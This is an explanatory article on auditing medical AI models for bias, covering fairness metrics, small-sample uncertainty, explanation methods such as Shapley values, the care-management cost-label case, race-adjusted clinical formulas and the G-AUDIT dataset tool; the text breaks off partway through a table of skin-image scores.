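# Auditing medical AI for bias with explanation tools

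## Bias audits and explanation methods: the background

In a bias audit of a medical AI model, an auditor compares how the model performs in different groups of patients, such as women and men, Black and white patients, or people with and without private insurance. The auditor may work for a hospital, a regulator, a university or the developer. The auditor looks for a disparity, which is a measured difference between groups in the model's errors, in its scores, or in the care that patients get because of it. Explanation methods are separate tools that describe which parts of an input influenced a model's output. Researchers have tried using them to find out where a disparity comes from.

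Makers of approved products publish few such comparisons. The US Food and Drug Administration had approved 1,247 AI-assisted medical devices by May 2025. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of approved devices in which fewer than 4% came with information on race or ethnicity and fewer than 19% on age groups.

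### What an audit measures

Most clinical models turn a patient's record or image into a score, usually an estimated probability of disease. Someone then picks a decision threshold, and the model flags every patient who scores at or above it. In an invented example, a model gives only three scores, and a hospital flags anyone scoring 30% or more. Each patient group being compared has 200 patients, 50 of them sick.

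| Score | Group A, sick | Group A, healthy | Group B, sick | Group B, healthy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25 | 25 | 15 | 6 |
| 30% | 15 | 35 | 15 | 18 |
| 10% | 10 | 90 | 20 | 126 |
| Total | 50 | 150 | 50 | 150 |

Sensitivity is the share of sick patients whom the model flags. It is 0.80 in group A (40 of 50) and 0.60 in group B (30 of 50). The false positive rate is the share of healthy patients whom the model wrongly flags. It is 0.40 in group A (60 of 150) and 0.16 in group B (24 of 150). The model misses twice as many sick patients in group B as in group A, but wrongly flags fewer healthy ones.

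AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not depend on a threshold. It is the chance that a random sick patient scores higher than a random healthy one, with a tie counting as half. Group A has 50 × 150 = 7,500 such pairs. Each of the 25 sick patients scored at 50% ranks above 125 healthy ones and ties with 25, which gives 25 × 137.5 = 3,437.5 points. The 15 scored at 30% add 1,612.5 points, and the 10 with the lowest score add 450. The total is 5,500 out of 7,500, an AUROC of 0.73. The same calculation for group B gives 5,490 points, which is also 0.73, so the model ranks patients about equally well in both groups.

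Calibration, the agreement between the estimated risk and the proportion of patients who turn out to be sick, differs between the groups. It is perfect in group A, where 10% of patients scored at 10% are sick, as are 30% of those scored at 30% and 50% of those scored at 50%. In group B, the proportions at the same scores are 14%, 45% and 71%. The average score in group B is 17.5%, but 25% of patients are sick, so a threshold that suits group A is too high for group B.

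Real models can also have nearly equal AUROC across patient groups but different error rates. Bissoto and colleagues trained a network to detect cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart, on chest X-rays. Its AUROC was 0.86 for Black patients and 0.85 for white patients, but its sensitivity was 0.60 for Black patients and 0.43 for white patients, and its false positive rates were 0.11 and 0.06, respectively. An auditor who looked only at AUROC would have missed these differences in error rates.

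Matos, Van Calster and colleagues (2026), in *Critical appraisal of fairness metrics for artificial intelligence-based clinical prediction models*, counted 63 fairness metrics across 42 articles. Only 19 of the metrics had an explicit health-care purpose. They recommend comparing AUROC between groups, because it does not depend on an arbitrary threshold, and accept sensitivity and false positive rates when the auditor reports both. These three metrics and 45 of the others treat the recorded diagnosis or outcome as the truth, so if the records are wrong more often for one group, that error carries over into the audit. The remaining 15 are calculated without the recorded outcome, from the model's output alone, such as the share of each group that it flags.

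An auditor also cannot require a model to be equal across groups on every measure at once. *Addressing Power of Equivalence Tests for Statistical Fairness Assessments* (Watson, Malik and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a model of colorectal cancer recurrence. Cancer came back in 13.1% of non-white patients and 9.5% of white patients. Even if the model had the same sensitivity and false positive rate in both groups, a high-risk flag would be right 16.7% of the time for non-white patients and 12.2% for white patients. So someone has to decide beforehand which errors matter most.

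### Small groups and synthetic patients

Another weakness of the invented table is that 50 sick patients is a small sample. The 95% interval for a proportion *p* measured on *n* people is roughly *p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For a sensitivity of 0.80 and 50 sick patients, that is 0.80 ± 0.11, so the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.69 to 0.91. The measured gap between the two groups is 0.20, but the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.02 to 0.38. Halving the margin of error takes four times as many sick patients.

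Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026) point out in *KAISEN*, a study of how audit procedures fail, that the effective sample for comparing sensitivity between groups is the number of sick patients in the smaller group. If a disease affects 5% of people, an auditor needs 1,000 members of a group to get 50 who have it. Clinical datasets often fall far short of this. *A decomposition of Fisher's information to inform sample size* gives the example of a kidney-injury dataset with 20,413 patients, 508 of them Asian. A standard formula would accept a random sample of 511 patients as big enough for building the model, but that sample would contain about 13 Asian patients.

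*P-WIN deployment* reports on a system that predicts critical deterioration in children in intensive care. Its sensitivity was 0.83 for white patients and 0.57 for Black patients (confidence interval 0.33 to 0.81 for Black patients). The *p*-value for the difference was .07, just above the usual cut-off for significance, and the paper describes the model as fair across demographic subgroups. That conclusion doesn't follow, because the results are compatible with both no gap and a very large one.

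Watson and colleagues propose that auditors presume a disparity between groups until the data show otherwise. The auditor sets in advance how large a difference would be tolerable and declares the groups equivalent only if the whole 90% interval falls inside that margin. This takes a lot of data. If a disease affects a quarter of patients, true sensitivity is 0.75 in both groups, and the tolerated ratio between the two sensitivities is 0.80 to 1.25, the audit needs about 1,200 patients when a quarter belong to the disadvantaged group and about 2,600 when a tenth do. For a disease that affects 1% of patients, it needs around 30,700. When the sample is too small, *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) recommends calling the group unresolved. In its simulations, a test detected the same planted gap in about 9% of runs with 5 people in the group and about 95% with 120.

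Another option is to generate synthetic images of the patients missing from the data. Ibrahim, Elen and colleagues (2026), in *Demographically-Conditioned Synthetic Medical Images for Bias Mitigation and Bias Detection*, tried this with chest CT scans and a COVID-19 classifier. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1, a public image generator, on real scans with captions that gave age, sex and diagnosis. It could then produce any number of scans of a chosen group, such as women under 20. They ran the classifier on 71,037 real image slices as the reference, 16,761 other real slices (about what an auditor might have in practice), and 71,037 synthetic slices.

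The synthetic set gave the same ranking of age-and-sex groups as the reference (a rank correlation of 1.00), while the small real set had a rank correlation of 0.61. The measure was the Matthews correlation coefficient, which combines all the right and wrong answers in one number. In groups with fewer than 1,500 slices in the small real set, the synthetic estimate was off by 0.081 on average and the real one by 0.183. In larger groups the real set was more accurate, with an error of 0.070 compared with 0.178 for the synthetic set.

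This result is promising, but the test conditions favored the generator. It was trained on 62,829 of the 87,798 real slices that the team later divided into the reference set and the small test set, and this overlap explains some of the agreement. The generator also controlled age poorly. In the synthetic set that matched the reference set in size, a separate classifier recovered the requested age band for about 37% of slices, compared with 20% for guessing among the five bands. The work covers only one generator and one dataset, so the team wants the 1,500-slice crossover measured again in each new setting.

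In *CompDiff enables fair and zero shot medical image generation across demographic intersections*, the same group (Ibrahim, Elen and colleagues, 2026) describes a related system that composes rare combinations of age, sex and race from separately learned parts. It reduced the error of performance estimates for rare groups on chest X-rays. But the rarest combinations in its training data had only 47 to 92 images each, and a generator that draws a group badly will give an auditor precise estimates that don't describe real patients. *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* (2026) points out that a faithful generator reproduces whatever bias its training data had, and that ordinary confidence intervals on synthetic data are badly wrong because they ignore the uncertainty in the generator itself. Generating more images narrows these intervals but adds no data from real patients.

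### Six origins of a disparity

If the gap is real, its origin (the step that produces it) could be the label, the sampling, the measurement, the input features, a learned shortcut or the decision threshold.

Label bias occurs when the recorded outcome misstates the true one differently for different groups. Undertesting is a common cause. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* explains that untested patients often enter the data as patients without the disease. If doctors test one group less, more of its sick members are recorded as healthy, and the model learns to rate the group as low-risk. The best-known case of label bias is a US care-management score that used spending as a stand-in for illness.

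Sampling determines who is in the data. *Perspective on Bias in Biomedical AI* (Rosen-Zvi, Kan-Tor and colleagues, 2026) reports that people of European ancestry make up over 78% of participants in genome-wide association studies but 16% of the world's population. Its clinical example is warfarin, a blood thinner with a narrow safe range. The genetic variants that predict the right dose well in Europeans explain much less of the variation in dose among patients of African descent, so dosing algorithms built on European data often fail for these patients.

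Bias can enter even earlier, when a device takes a measurement. A pulse oximeter estimates blood oxygen by shining light through a finger, and skin pigment interferes with the estimate. Roy and colleagues cite a study in which oximeters gave reassuring readings despite dangerously low oxygen three times as often in Black patients as in white patients. Any model that takes these readings as input also takes in their errors.

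Bias can also come from an explicit input feature. Older formulas for kidney function included a race term that raised the estimate for Black patients, so the same blood result looked like milder disease. *From Algorithm to Bedside* lists similar corrections in lung-function tests and obstetric risk calculators.

A shortcut is a cue that predicts the label in the data but is not a sign of the disease. The standard example is the chest drain, which doctors insert to treat a pneumothorax, or collapsed lung. *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (2025) mentions this example along with X-ray watermarks. A network that learns to detect drains will perform very well on patients already under treatment but miss those who still need a diagnosis. If one group gets drains less often, the shortcut creates a disparity between groups. Bissoto and colleagues note that apparent differences between the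 sexes on chest X-rays often come from such support devices.

The threshold is the last step. The enlarged-heart classifier fits a threshold problem, since it ranked Black and white patients about equally well but made different errors at one common cut-off. A separate threshold for each group can shrink such a gap without retraining, and Roy and colleagues found that it did so in all 48 runs on synthetic patient records. But shrinking the gap this way doesn't prove that the threshold caused it. Group B's low scores in the invented table might come from biased labels, and a lower threshold would hide that.

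### Existence, origin and amplification

Whether a disparity exists, where it comes from and whether the model enlarges it are separate questions, and answering one does little to answer the others.

Auditors can check whether a disparity exists by comparing error rates between groups, with uncertainty intervals, and they don't need an explanation method to do it. According to Roy and colleagues, an audit that finds no disparity can mean that there is none, that the auditor looked at the wrong features, or that the group was too small. The auditor may also have picked the wrong groups. When Bissoto and colleagues let an algorithm cluster the X-rays by how the networks represented them, sensitivity ranged from 0.10 to 0.98 across the 15 clusters, but only from 0.39 to 0.60 across groups defined by recorded attributes such as age, race and camera angle.

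The data alone may not show where a bias comes from, because that is a causal question. Jones and Glocker (2025) argue in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* that opposing causal accounts can fit the same dataset equally well. For example, a group may have fewer recorded cases because it is healthier or because its doctors are missing disease, and these explanations call for opposite corrections. Choosing between them requires outside knowledge of how the hospital produced the records.

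Their own experiment shows that the effect of a bias can vary even when its origin is known. For eleven combinations of dataset and patient attribute, they relabelled 25% of the sick patients in one group as healthy, trained classifiers on the result and tested them on correct labels. Accuracy tended to fall for the mislabelled group when a network could easily tell the groups apart from the image, but did not drop significantly otherwise.

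A diagnostic tool can also fail without any sign of it. Roy and colleagues built one to separate biased labels from reliance on proxy features (inputs that stand in for group membership). It was right in all 144 controlled cases, but when they gave it the wrong proxy columns, it got none of 48 cases right and gave no warning.

A model amplifies bias when its predictions differ more between groups than its training data does. Suppose doctors recorded heart attacks in 30% of men and 20% of women. A model that predicts 30% and 20% reproduces the difference, while one that predicts 34% and 16% amplifies it. The definition applies whether or not the original difference was justified. Measuring amplification properly takes more care than this simple comparison, particularly for language models.

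### How the explanation methods work

Feature attribution divides a model's output among its inputs. The most common way to do it is the Shapley value, which comes from a 1953 paper in game theory. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, give it for feature *j* in this form:

$$\phi_j = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{j\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl(v(S \cup \{j\}) - v(S)\bigr)$$

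Here *F* is the set of all features, *S* is any set of features without *j*, and *v*(*S*) is the model's output when only the features in *S* are known. The bracket is the change in output when *j* is added to *S*. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the features in *S* come before *j*. The Shapley value is therefore the average contribution of *j* over all orders of adding the features.

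With two features, there are only two orders in which to add them. Suppose a model predicts the risk of death in intensive care from age and lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood when tissues lack oxygen. It predicts a 10% risk for a young patient with normal lactate, 16% for an old patient with normal lactate, 20% for a young patient with high lactate and 40% for an old patient with high lactate. We can explain the 40% by using the young patient with normal lactate as the baseline. Age adds 6 points if it comes first (10 to 16) and 20 if it comes second (20 to 40), for an average of 13. Lactate adds 10 points if it comes first and 24 if it comes second, for an average of 17. The two averages add up to 30 points, the difference between 10% and 40%.

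If the baseline is instead an old patient with normal lactate, whose risk is 16%, age adds nothing in either order because the patient and the baseline are the same age. Lactate gets all 24 points, and age drops from 13 points to zero, although the model and the patient haven't changed. This matters in a fairness audit because an auditor who explains each group's scores against a baseline from that same group will see no contribution from anything its members all share.

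SHAP, the software most people use, takes the average prediction over some background data as its baseline. *TrustyAI Explainability Toolkit* (2021) demonstrates the effect of the background data with a model that adds up its inputs, 1 + 2 + 3 + 4. The contributions are 1, 2, 3 and 4 against a background of zeros, but all four are negative against random background values between 0 and 10, and both results are arithmetically correct.

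When features are correlated, it also matters how an explanation method fills in a feature it treats as unknown. One version draws values from the background data, whatever the patient's other features are. Another uses only values that fit what is already known about the patient. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the right choice depends on the application. If a model uses the patient's postcode but not race, the first version gives race an attribution of zero, while the second can give it a non-zero attribution because race predicts postcode. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, object to giving credit to a feature the model never uses. Zero describes the model's code more accurately, but it does not show that the model is unbiased, since postcode may be acting as a proxy for race.

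An attribution describes the model, not the world. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026) warns that a feature with a high attribution may be a proxy for something nobody measured. If a model puts great weight on the number of past hospital visits, this doesn't mean that visits make people ill, and an auditor can't tell from the weight whether a patient with few visits was healthy or couldn't get an appointment. *cc-Shapley* (2026) goes further and calls it an illusion that, without causal knowledge, attribution can show whether a model is correct.

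Different methods also give different explanations of the same prediction. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between these explanations was below 0.5. Developers can also build a model so that its attributions look harmless. This is one reason Popoola and Sheppard hold that explanations computed after training cannot certify that a decision process is fair.

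Heat maps, also called saliency maps, are attributions for images. The simplest kind colours each pixel by how much a tiny change in it would change the output. Grad-CAM, a popular variant, does this with the coarser patterns in a late layer of the network and lays the result over the image as a blurry patch. A heat map shows which area influenced the output but not which feature in that area did. A bright patch on a chest X-ray could reflect a collapsed lung or the drain used to treat it.

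Concept-based explanations describe a model's predictions in terms a clinician would use. For a skin-lesion classifier, the explanation might be that a "blue-whitish veil" raised the melanoma score. The researcher usually has to supply the concepts, often through example images, and the explanation then omits any concept that nobody thought of. The best-known method, TCAV, represents a concept as a direction in the network's internal activations and measures how a prediction responds to changes in that direction.

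Counterfactuals are the most direct test. The auditor copies an input, changes one property, for example by replacing "he" with "she" in a clinical note, and checks whether the output changes. If it does, the model uses that property, at least in that case. Changing only one property is hard. Switching the sex in a hospital record leaves the blood values as they were, even though some differ between the sexes, so the resulting patient may be unlike any in the model's training data. For images, the auditor needs a generator such as RoentMod, which adds disease to or removes it from an existing chest X-ray and is meant to leave the rest of the anatomy unchanged. Any unintended change the generator makes can also affect the model's output.

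A few public datasets turn up again and again in this research:

- MIMIC-III holds anonymised records of more than 40,000 intensive-care patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, from 2001 to 2012.
- MIMIC-IV is its successor, with later admissions to the same hospital, including stays outside intensive care.
- MIMIC-CXR contains about 377,000 chest X-rays from that hospital, with the radiologists' reports.
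- CheXpert contains about 224,000 chest X-rays from Stanford, with disease labels that software extracted from the reports.
- ISIC, the archive of the International Skin Imaging Collaboration, is a collection of skin-lesion images, many of them taken through a dermatoscope, a magnifying instrument for examining skin.

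## A care-management score: bias in the label

Many US health systems run programs that give patients with complex needs dedicated nurses and extra primary care appointments. Places are expensive, so the health systems use commercial risk scores to choose patients. By industry estimates, these scores cover about 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) audited one of the largest.

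The team studied 6,079 Black and 43,539 white insured primary care patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. The hospital automatically put forward patients who scored above the 97th percentile, and asked doctors to consider enrolling their patients who scored between the 55th and 97th percentiles. In an interview for the Commonwealth Fund's *Can AI improve health without perpetuating bias*, Obermeyer said that patients in the bottom half were never considered, and that his follow-up work found many other health systems using the score in a similar way.

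### Equal scores, unequal health

The score was supposed to identify need for care, so the team checked whether Black and white patients with the same score were equally sick. In symbols, an unbiased score satisfies

$$E[H \mid R, \text{Black}] = E[H \mid R, \text{white}]$$

where *R* is the score and *H* is a measure of the patient's health in the year the score was meant to predict. The measures of health came from the hospital's electronic records, while the score itself used insurance claims.

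Black patients were sicker on average than white patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. At equal scores, Black patients' systolic blood pressure was also 5.7 mmHg higher, and their HbA1c, a measure of long-term blood sugar, was 0.6 percentage points higher. These measurements are important because a count of diagnoses depends on who gets to see a doctor. If Black patients had more undiagnosed illness, the actual difference in chronic conditions was larger than the counts show.

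Comparing average scores would have been misleading because Black patients were much sicker than white patients, with an average of 1.90 active conditions compared with 1.20. Yet their average scores were similar, at the 52nd percentile for Black patients and the 50th for white patients. Black patients also made up 17.7% of those above the automatic cut-off but only 11.9% of the sample, which could make the score seem to favor them.

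The team simulated a corrected score to estimate how many Black patients the original left out. They took a white patient just above the cut-off and a Black patient just below it, and swapped them if the Black patient had more chronic conditions. They repeated this until the patients near the cut-off were equally sick. The share of Black patients in the automatically selected group rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

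### Cost in place of illness

Outside auditors rarely see how a commercial model was built, but this team had its inputs, its outputs and the outcome it was trained to predict. The inputs were the previous year's claims data, including age, sex, type of insurance, diagnoses, procedures, medications and costs. The developer deliberately left out race. The label was the patient's total medical spending in the following year.

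The score predicted spending about equally well for Black and white patients. At the median score, later spending was $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients. In the top 5% of scores, it was $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients. An auditor who accepted spending as the true outcome would have found very little wrong.

Spending did not reflect illness equally in Black and White patients. With the number of chronic conditions held constant, Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients, and the difference was still $1,144 with the specific illnesses held constant. Black patients had lower costs for inpatient surgery and outpatient specialists, but higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including transport, competing demands from work and child care, distrust of the health system and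 the way doctors treat Black patients. Their data don't show how much each one contributes.

This is label bias, even if the recorded dollar amounts are all correct, because the developer wanted to know who needed care but trained the model on who had received it. In a 2020 *Nature* article, reprinted in Stoyanovich and Wood's *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*, Kusner and Loftus use the same case to argue that anyone who predicts need from cost must work out how access to care affects cost and how ethnicity affects access. The claims data alone are not enough to work that out.

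### Retraining on other labels

The team then trained three models of their own that differed only in the label. One predicted total cost, another predicted avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third predicted the number of chronic conditions that would flare up during the year. None used race. The team trained each model on two thirds of the data and tested it on the rest. The table describes the patients each model placed at or above the 97th percentile.

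| Label used in training | Black share of the group | Group's share of all costs | Group's share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the label from total cost to chronic conditions nearly doubled the share of Black patients, to 26.7%. This is the paper's best evidence that the disparity came from the label, because nothing else about the models changed. The new model was worse at finding expensive patients and better at finding sick ones. The share was still well below the 46.5% in the simulation, but the simulation used the conditions patients turned out to have, which a real model has to predict.

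Doctors did little to correct the score. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Random selection among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, and the difference was not significant in the paper's test (*P* = 0.83). Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health at each level of the score would have given 26.9%.

After the team contacted the manufacturer, the manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 commercially insured patients across the country. It found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The manufacturer and the researchers then tried a label that combined health with cost, without changing the rest of the model. The excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84%. They planned to build such improvements into a later version of the product.

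Obermeyer returned to the subject in June 2026 in *Is AI (Still) Biased?*, a podcast episode from KFF, a US health-policy research organization. The episode covers the industry's progress since the audit. According to KFF's summary, the speakers stress that the context around the data determines whether an AI tool is useful and fair. For the care-management score, the missing context was that equally sick patients had not received equal care.

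### Why attribution alone would have missed it

The audit did not rely on feature attribution, and an invented example shows why attribution would not have been enough. Suppose groups A and B are the same size and equally ill, with an average of two chronic conditions per person. A condition costs $2,500 a year in group A but $1,750 in group B, which is 30% less, because people in group B get less treatment. Each person's costs stay the same from year to year. A developer trains a model to predict next year's cost from last year's cost and race. Last year's cost predicts next year's perfectly, so the model gives race no weight.

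The program takes anyone with a predicted cost of at least $10,000. A patient in group A with four conditions qualifies, but a patient in group B needs six, because the predicted cost in group B is $7,000 with four conditions and $8,750 with five.

An auditor calculates Shapley values against the average prediction for everyone, which is $4,250. Past cost contributes $5,750 for the patient in group A with four conditions and $2,750 for the equally sick patient in group B. Race contributes nothing for either patient. These attributions are correct, because the model ignores race, but they would be the same if group B had lower costs because its members were healthier. The version of the Shapley value that allows for correlated features would attribute part of the prediction to race in both situations. To tell the two situations apart, the auditor needs a measure of illness that doesn't depend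 on spending.

### Splitting a group gap by feature

Attributions can also explain a gap between groups. An auditor first attributes every patient's prediction to the input features, using the same baseline for everyone. The auditor then averages each feature's attributions within each group and subtracts one average from the other. Because each patient's attributions add up to the prediction minus the baseline, the differences add up to the whole gap:

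$$\bar f_A - \bar f_B = \sum_j \left(\bar\phi_{j,A} - \bar\phi_{j,B}\right)$$

Here $\bar f_A$ is the average prediction in group A, and $\bar\phi_{j,A}$ is the average attribution of feature *j* in that group. In the cost example, the average predictions are $5,000 in group A and $3,500 in group B. Past cost has an average attribution of +$750 in group A and −$750 in group B, so it accounts for the entire $1,500 gap, and race accounts for none of it.

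*Explaining quantitative measures of fairness*, a tutorial in SHAP's documentation, tests this method on 10,000 simulated loan applicants. About half are women, and women and men are equally likely to default. A model predicts default from job history, reported income, credit inquiries and late payments. The tutorial then adds errors to the data and checks which inputs the decomposition attributes the gap to.

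| Planted error | Gap in predicted risk | Where the decomposition puts it |
|---|---|---|
| None | No significant gap | Nowhere |
| Feature: women's income under-reported | Women rated riskier | Reported income |
| Feature: women's late payments under-reported | Women rated safer | Late payments |
| Label: women's defaults under-reported | No significant gap | Nowhere |
| Label: the same, with a shopping score added as an input | Women rated safer | Shopping score |
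| Both: the same, with women's job history also under-reported | No measurable gap | Shopping score and job history, in opposite directions |

The decomposition located both of the errors planted in a single feature. It also separated two errors that cancelled out in the total, which would not have shown up in a comparison of average predictions. But according to SHAP's documentation, the result for income would look the same if women really did earn less, so someone still has to check whether the feature that accounts for the gap is wrong.

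The method did much worse with errors in the label. When the simulation lowered women's recorded default rate from 40% to 30%, neither the predictions nor the attributions differed between the sexes. None of the four inputs was related to sex, so the model could not learn that women's defaults were under-recorded. The label error was invisible in this case, but it also did not make the model treat the sexes differently.

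That changed when the tutorial added a shopping score that was higher for women on average. The model used the score to reproduce the error in the label, and the decomposition assigned the gap to the score. The score was measured correctly, so an auditor who checked it for measurement errors, as the income example would suggest, would not have found the cause. This situation is more realistic, because most medical records contain many inputs related to race or sex.

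The tutorial separates the two kinds of error by retraining the model with sex as an input. In the last scenario, the part of the gap assigned to the shopping score then moved to sex, while the part assigned to job history stayed where it was. The tutorial concludes that the first part came from the label and the second from the feature. The retraining is only for diagnosis, since the retrained model has a larger gap than the original.

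This test would probably not have worked on the care-management score. In the cost example, race is already an input and gets no weight, because past cost contains the same distortion as the label. In the real data, Black and white patients with the same score had roughly the same costs the following year, so adding race would probably not have improved the predictions much either. The team did reveal the problem by retraining with a different label, which they could build only because they had health records.

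### Race terms in clinical formulas

The care-management score would have passed a check for race among its inputs, but some older clinical formulas fail it. The best known is the former equation for the estimated glomerular filtration rate (eGFR), a measure of how well the kidneys filter blood. Oza (2026) reports in *Removing race from kidney function algorithm helped more Black patients access transplants* that the equation inflated Black patients' results by around 16% to 21%. A Black patient whose result would have been 18 without the race term was given about 21. US patients who are not on dialysis can start to build up waiting time for a transplant once their eGFR is 20 or lower, so this patient would have had to wait for the disease to get worse.

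Auditors can find an explicit race term by inspection, without Shapley values. The Markup's *Is the patient Black?* (2025) describes one such term as a box to check. According to the Health Policy Institute of Ohio's *Researchers remove race from childbirth calculator in effort to advance equity* (2021), the calculator for vaginal birth after a cesarean included the questions "African-American?" and "Hispanic?", and answering yes could sharply lower the predicted chance of success. A version without these questions has replaced it. Inspection also shows how much such a term changes the result, but deciding whether the adjustment is medically justified takes outside evidence.

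In the kidney case, the remedy included both a new equation and restored waiting time. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network, which sets US transplant policy, required hospitals to give back waiting time to Black patients whom the old equation had delayed. According to a summary by epocrates, a reference service for clinicians, a March 2026 study by Khazanchi and colleagues found that more than 21,000 candidates gained waiting time between January 2023 and June 2025, with a median gain of 1.7 years. The policy was associated with 5.3 additional transplants per 1,000 listings of Black candidates. The study compared transplant rates before and after the change, as Mass General Brigham's *National policy associated with increased kidney transplants for Black patients* explains, so other changes over the same years could account for part of the increase.

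The same network removed Black donor race from its index of donor kidney quality in October 2024, according to *Impact of the 2024 Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network Kidney Donor Profile* (2026). KFF's November 2026 review, *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026), reports that more and more specialties and institutions are giving up tools that adjust for race. The change is incomplete even for kidneys, where a race-free eGFR equation has existed since 2021 but health systems have adopted it unevenly, according to McGovern's *From Equation to Equity* (2026). In June 2026, the National Kidney Foundation (2026) and a coalition of US pharmacy organizations were still calling for a nationwide switch to race-free estimates in decisions about medication.

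## G-AUDIT: looking for the source in the dataset before training

Obermeyer and colleagues audited a finished product, but developers can also look for sources of bias in the data before training a model. Researchers at Johns Hopkins University and the FDA built a tool for this called G-AUDIT (Generalized Attribute Utility and Detectability-Induced bias Testing). They described it in 2025 in *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI*, and *npj Digital Medicine* has since published the study, according to ICT&health's *New tool detects hidden bias in medical AI* (2026).

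The same article illustrates the tool's purpose with a set of skin images from two clinics, one for patients at high risk of skin cancer and the other a general dermatology practice with far fewer cancers. The clinics used different cameras, and one clinic regularly placed a ruler in the picture to track a lesion's growth. A network trained on these images could learn to treat a certain camera, or a ruler, as a sign of cancer.

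G-AUDIT looks for such cues among the attributes recorded with each image, note or patient record, such as the patient's sex or the year of collection. It gives every attribute two scores, utility and detectability.

### Utility and detectability

Utility is how much an attribute *A* tells you about the label *Y*. The tool measures it as mutual information:

$$\text{utility} = MI(A;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid A)$$

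*H*(*Y*) is the entropy of the label, a measure of uncertainty in bits. It is 1 when malignant and benign images are equally common and 0 when all images have the same label. *H*(*Y* | *A*) is the average uncertainty that remains once the attribute is known. G-AUDIT rescales the result so that 1 means the attribute determines the label, and corrects it for chance.

Suppose half of the images come from a cancer clinic, where 80% of lesions are malignant, and half from a general practice, where 20% are. Half of all the lesions are malignant, so the label has 1 bit of uncertainty. Knowing the site reduces this to 0.72 bits, so the site has a utility of 0.28. Someone who knew only the site could guess the diagnosis correctly 80% of the time.

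But a model usually gets the image without the metadata, so it can exploit the clinic only if the image gives the clinic away. Detectability measures this. The auditor trains a second model to predict the attribute from the data, and then calculates the mutual information between the true attribute and the prediction *Â*:

$$\text{detectability} = MI(A;\hat A) = H(A) - H(A \mid \hat A)$$

The auditor splits the data into parts and predicts each part with a model trained on the others, so the audit covers every record without testing any model on its own training data.

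An attribute can act as a shortcut only if it is both detectable in the image and related to the diagnosis. A model that receives only the image can't use an attribute that leaves no trace there, however well it predicts the diagnosis, and detecting an unrelated attribute doesn't improve the model's predictions.

In the two-clinic example, though, the second model could guess the clinic correctly 80% of the time just by recognizing cancer, without picking up any trace of the camera. Pavlak, Drenkow and colleagues (2023) demonstrated this problem in *Data AUDIT*, an earlier version of the method, using an artifact that didn't exist. They left the images unchanged but recorded some as containing the artifact, more often when the lesion was malignant. Networks trained to find the artifact did much better than chance when the link to malignancy was strong enough. Once the team held the diagnosis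 fixed in the calculation, the apparent detectability was indistinguishable from zero. G-AUDIT handles the problem by training a separate attribute predictor for each value of the label.

Holding the label fixed suits cases where the disease affects the data, as cancer affects how a lesion looks. It can mislead when the data affects the label. The G-AUDIT paper gives the example of trauma and disease, either of which can kill a patient. Among patients who died, those without wounds are more likely to have had a serious disease, so trauma and disease look related even if they are unrelated among patients in general. The tool doesn't hold the label fixed in such cases. The auditor therefore has to know whether the disease affects the data or the data affects the label, or calculate detectability with and without the label fixed.

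### Turning utility into a loss of AUROC

A utility of 0.05 means little to most clinicians, so G-AUDIT has an optional calibration step that translates utility into a loss of AUROC:

1. The auditor adds an artificial cue that a model can't miss, such as a watermark on an image, an extra word in a note or an extra column in a table.
2. The cue matches the label in every record at first. The auditor then reverses it in some records to lower its utility to a chosen level.
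3. The auditor trains a diagnostic model at each level and tests it twice, once with the cue related to the label as in training and once with the relation completely reversed, so that every benign case has the cue and no malignant case does.
4. The difference between the two AUROCs is the approximate worst-case loss for an attribute with that utility.

In the two-clinic example, a model that relied only on the clinic would have an AUROC of 0.80 on similar data. Its AUROC would drop to 0 on a test set where every malignant lesion came from the general practice and every benign one from the cancer clinic. Real models also use the lesion itself, so their AUROC would fall less.

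The best evidence that the two scores predict anything about trained models comes from Pavlak and colleagues. They planted cues in skin images, using 36 combinations of cue and strength of association, and trained models on the results. Their test detected the cue in 32 combinations. The other four used very light image compression, which had almost no effect on the trained models. Among cues with the same utility, the more detectable ones generally caused larger losses, with rank correlations between 0.72 and 0.80. Because the cues were artificial and tested in a single dataset, the result may not apply to something as diffuse as a clinic's way of taking pictures.

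The worst case is also very pessimistic, because a new hospital might have no link between camera and cancer but is unlikely to have exactly the opposite link. The calibration measures a loss in overall performance rather than a disparity between groups of patients.

### Skin images

The first application was ISIC 2019, a public training set of 25,331 skin-lesion images, with labels reduced to malignant or benign. *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* reports these scores:

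| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of collection | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Location on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
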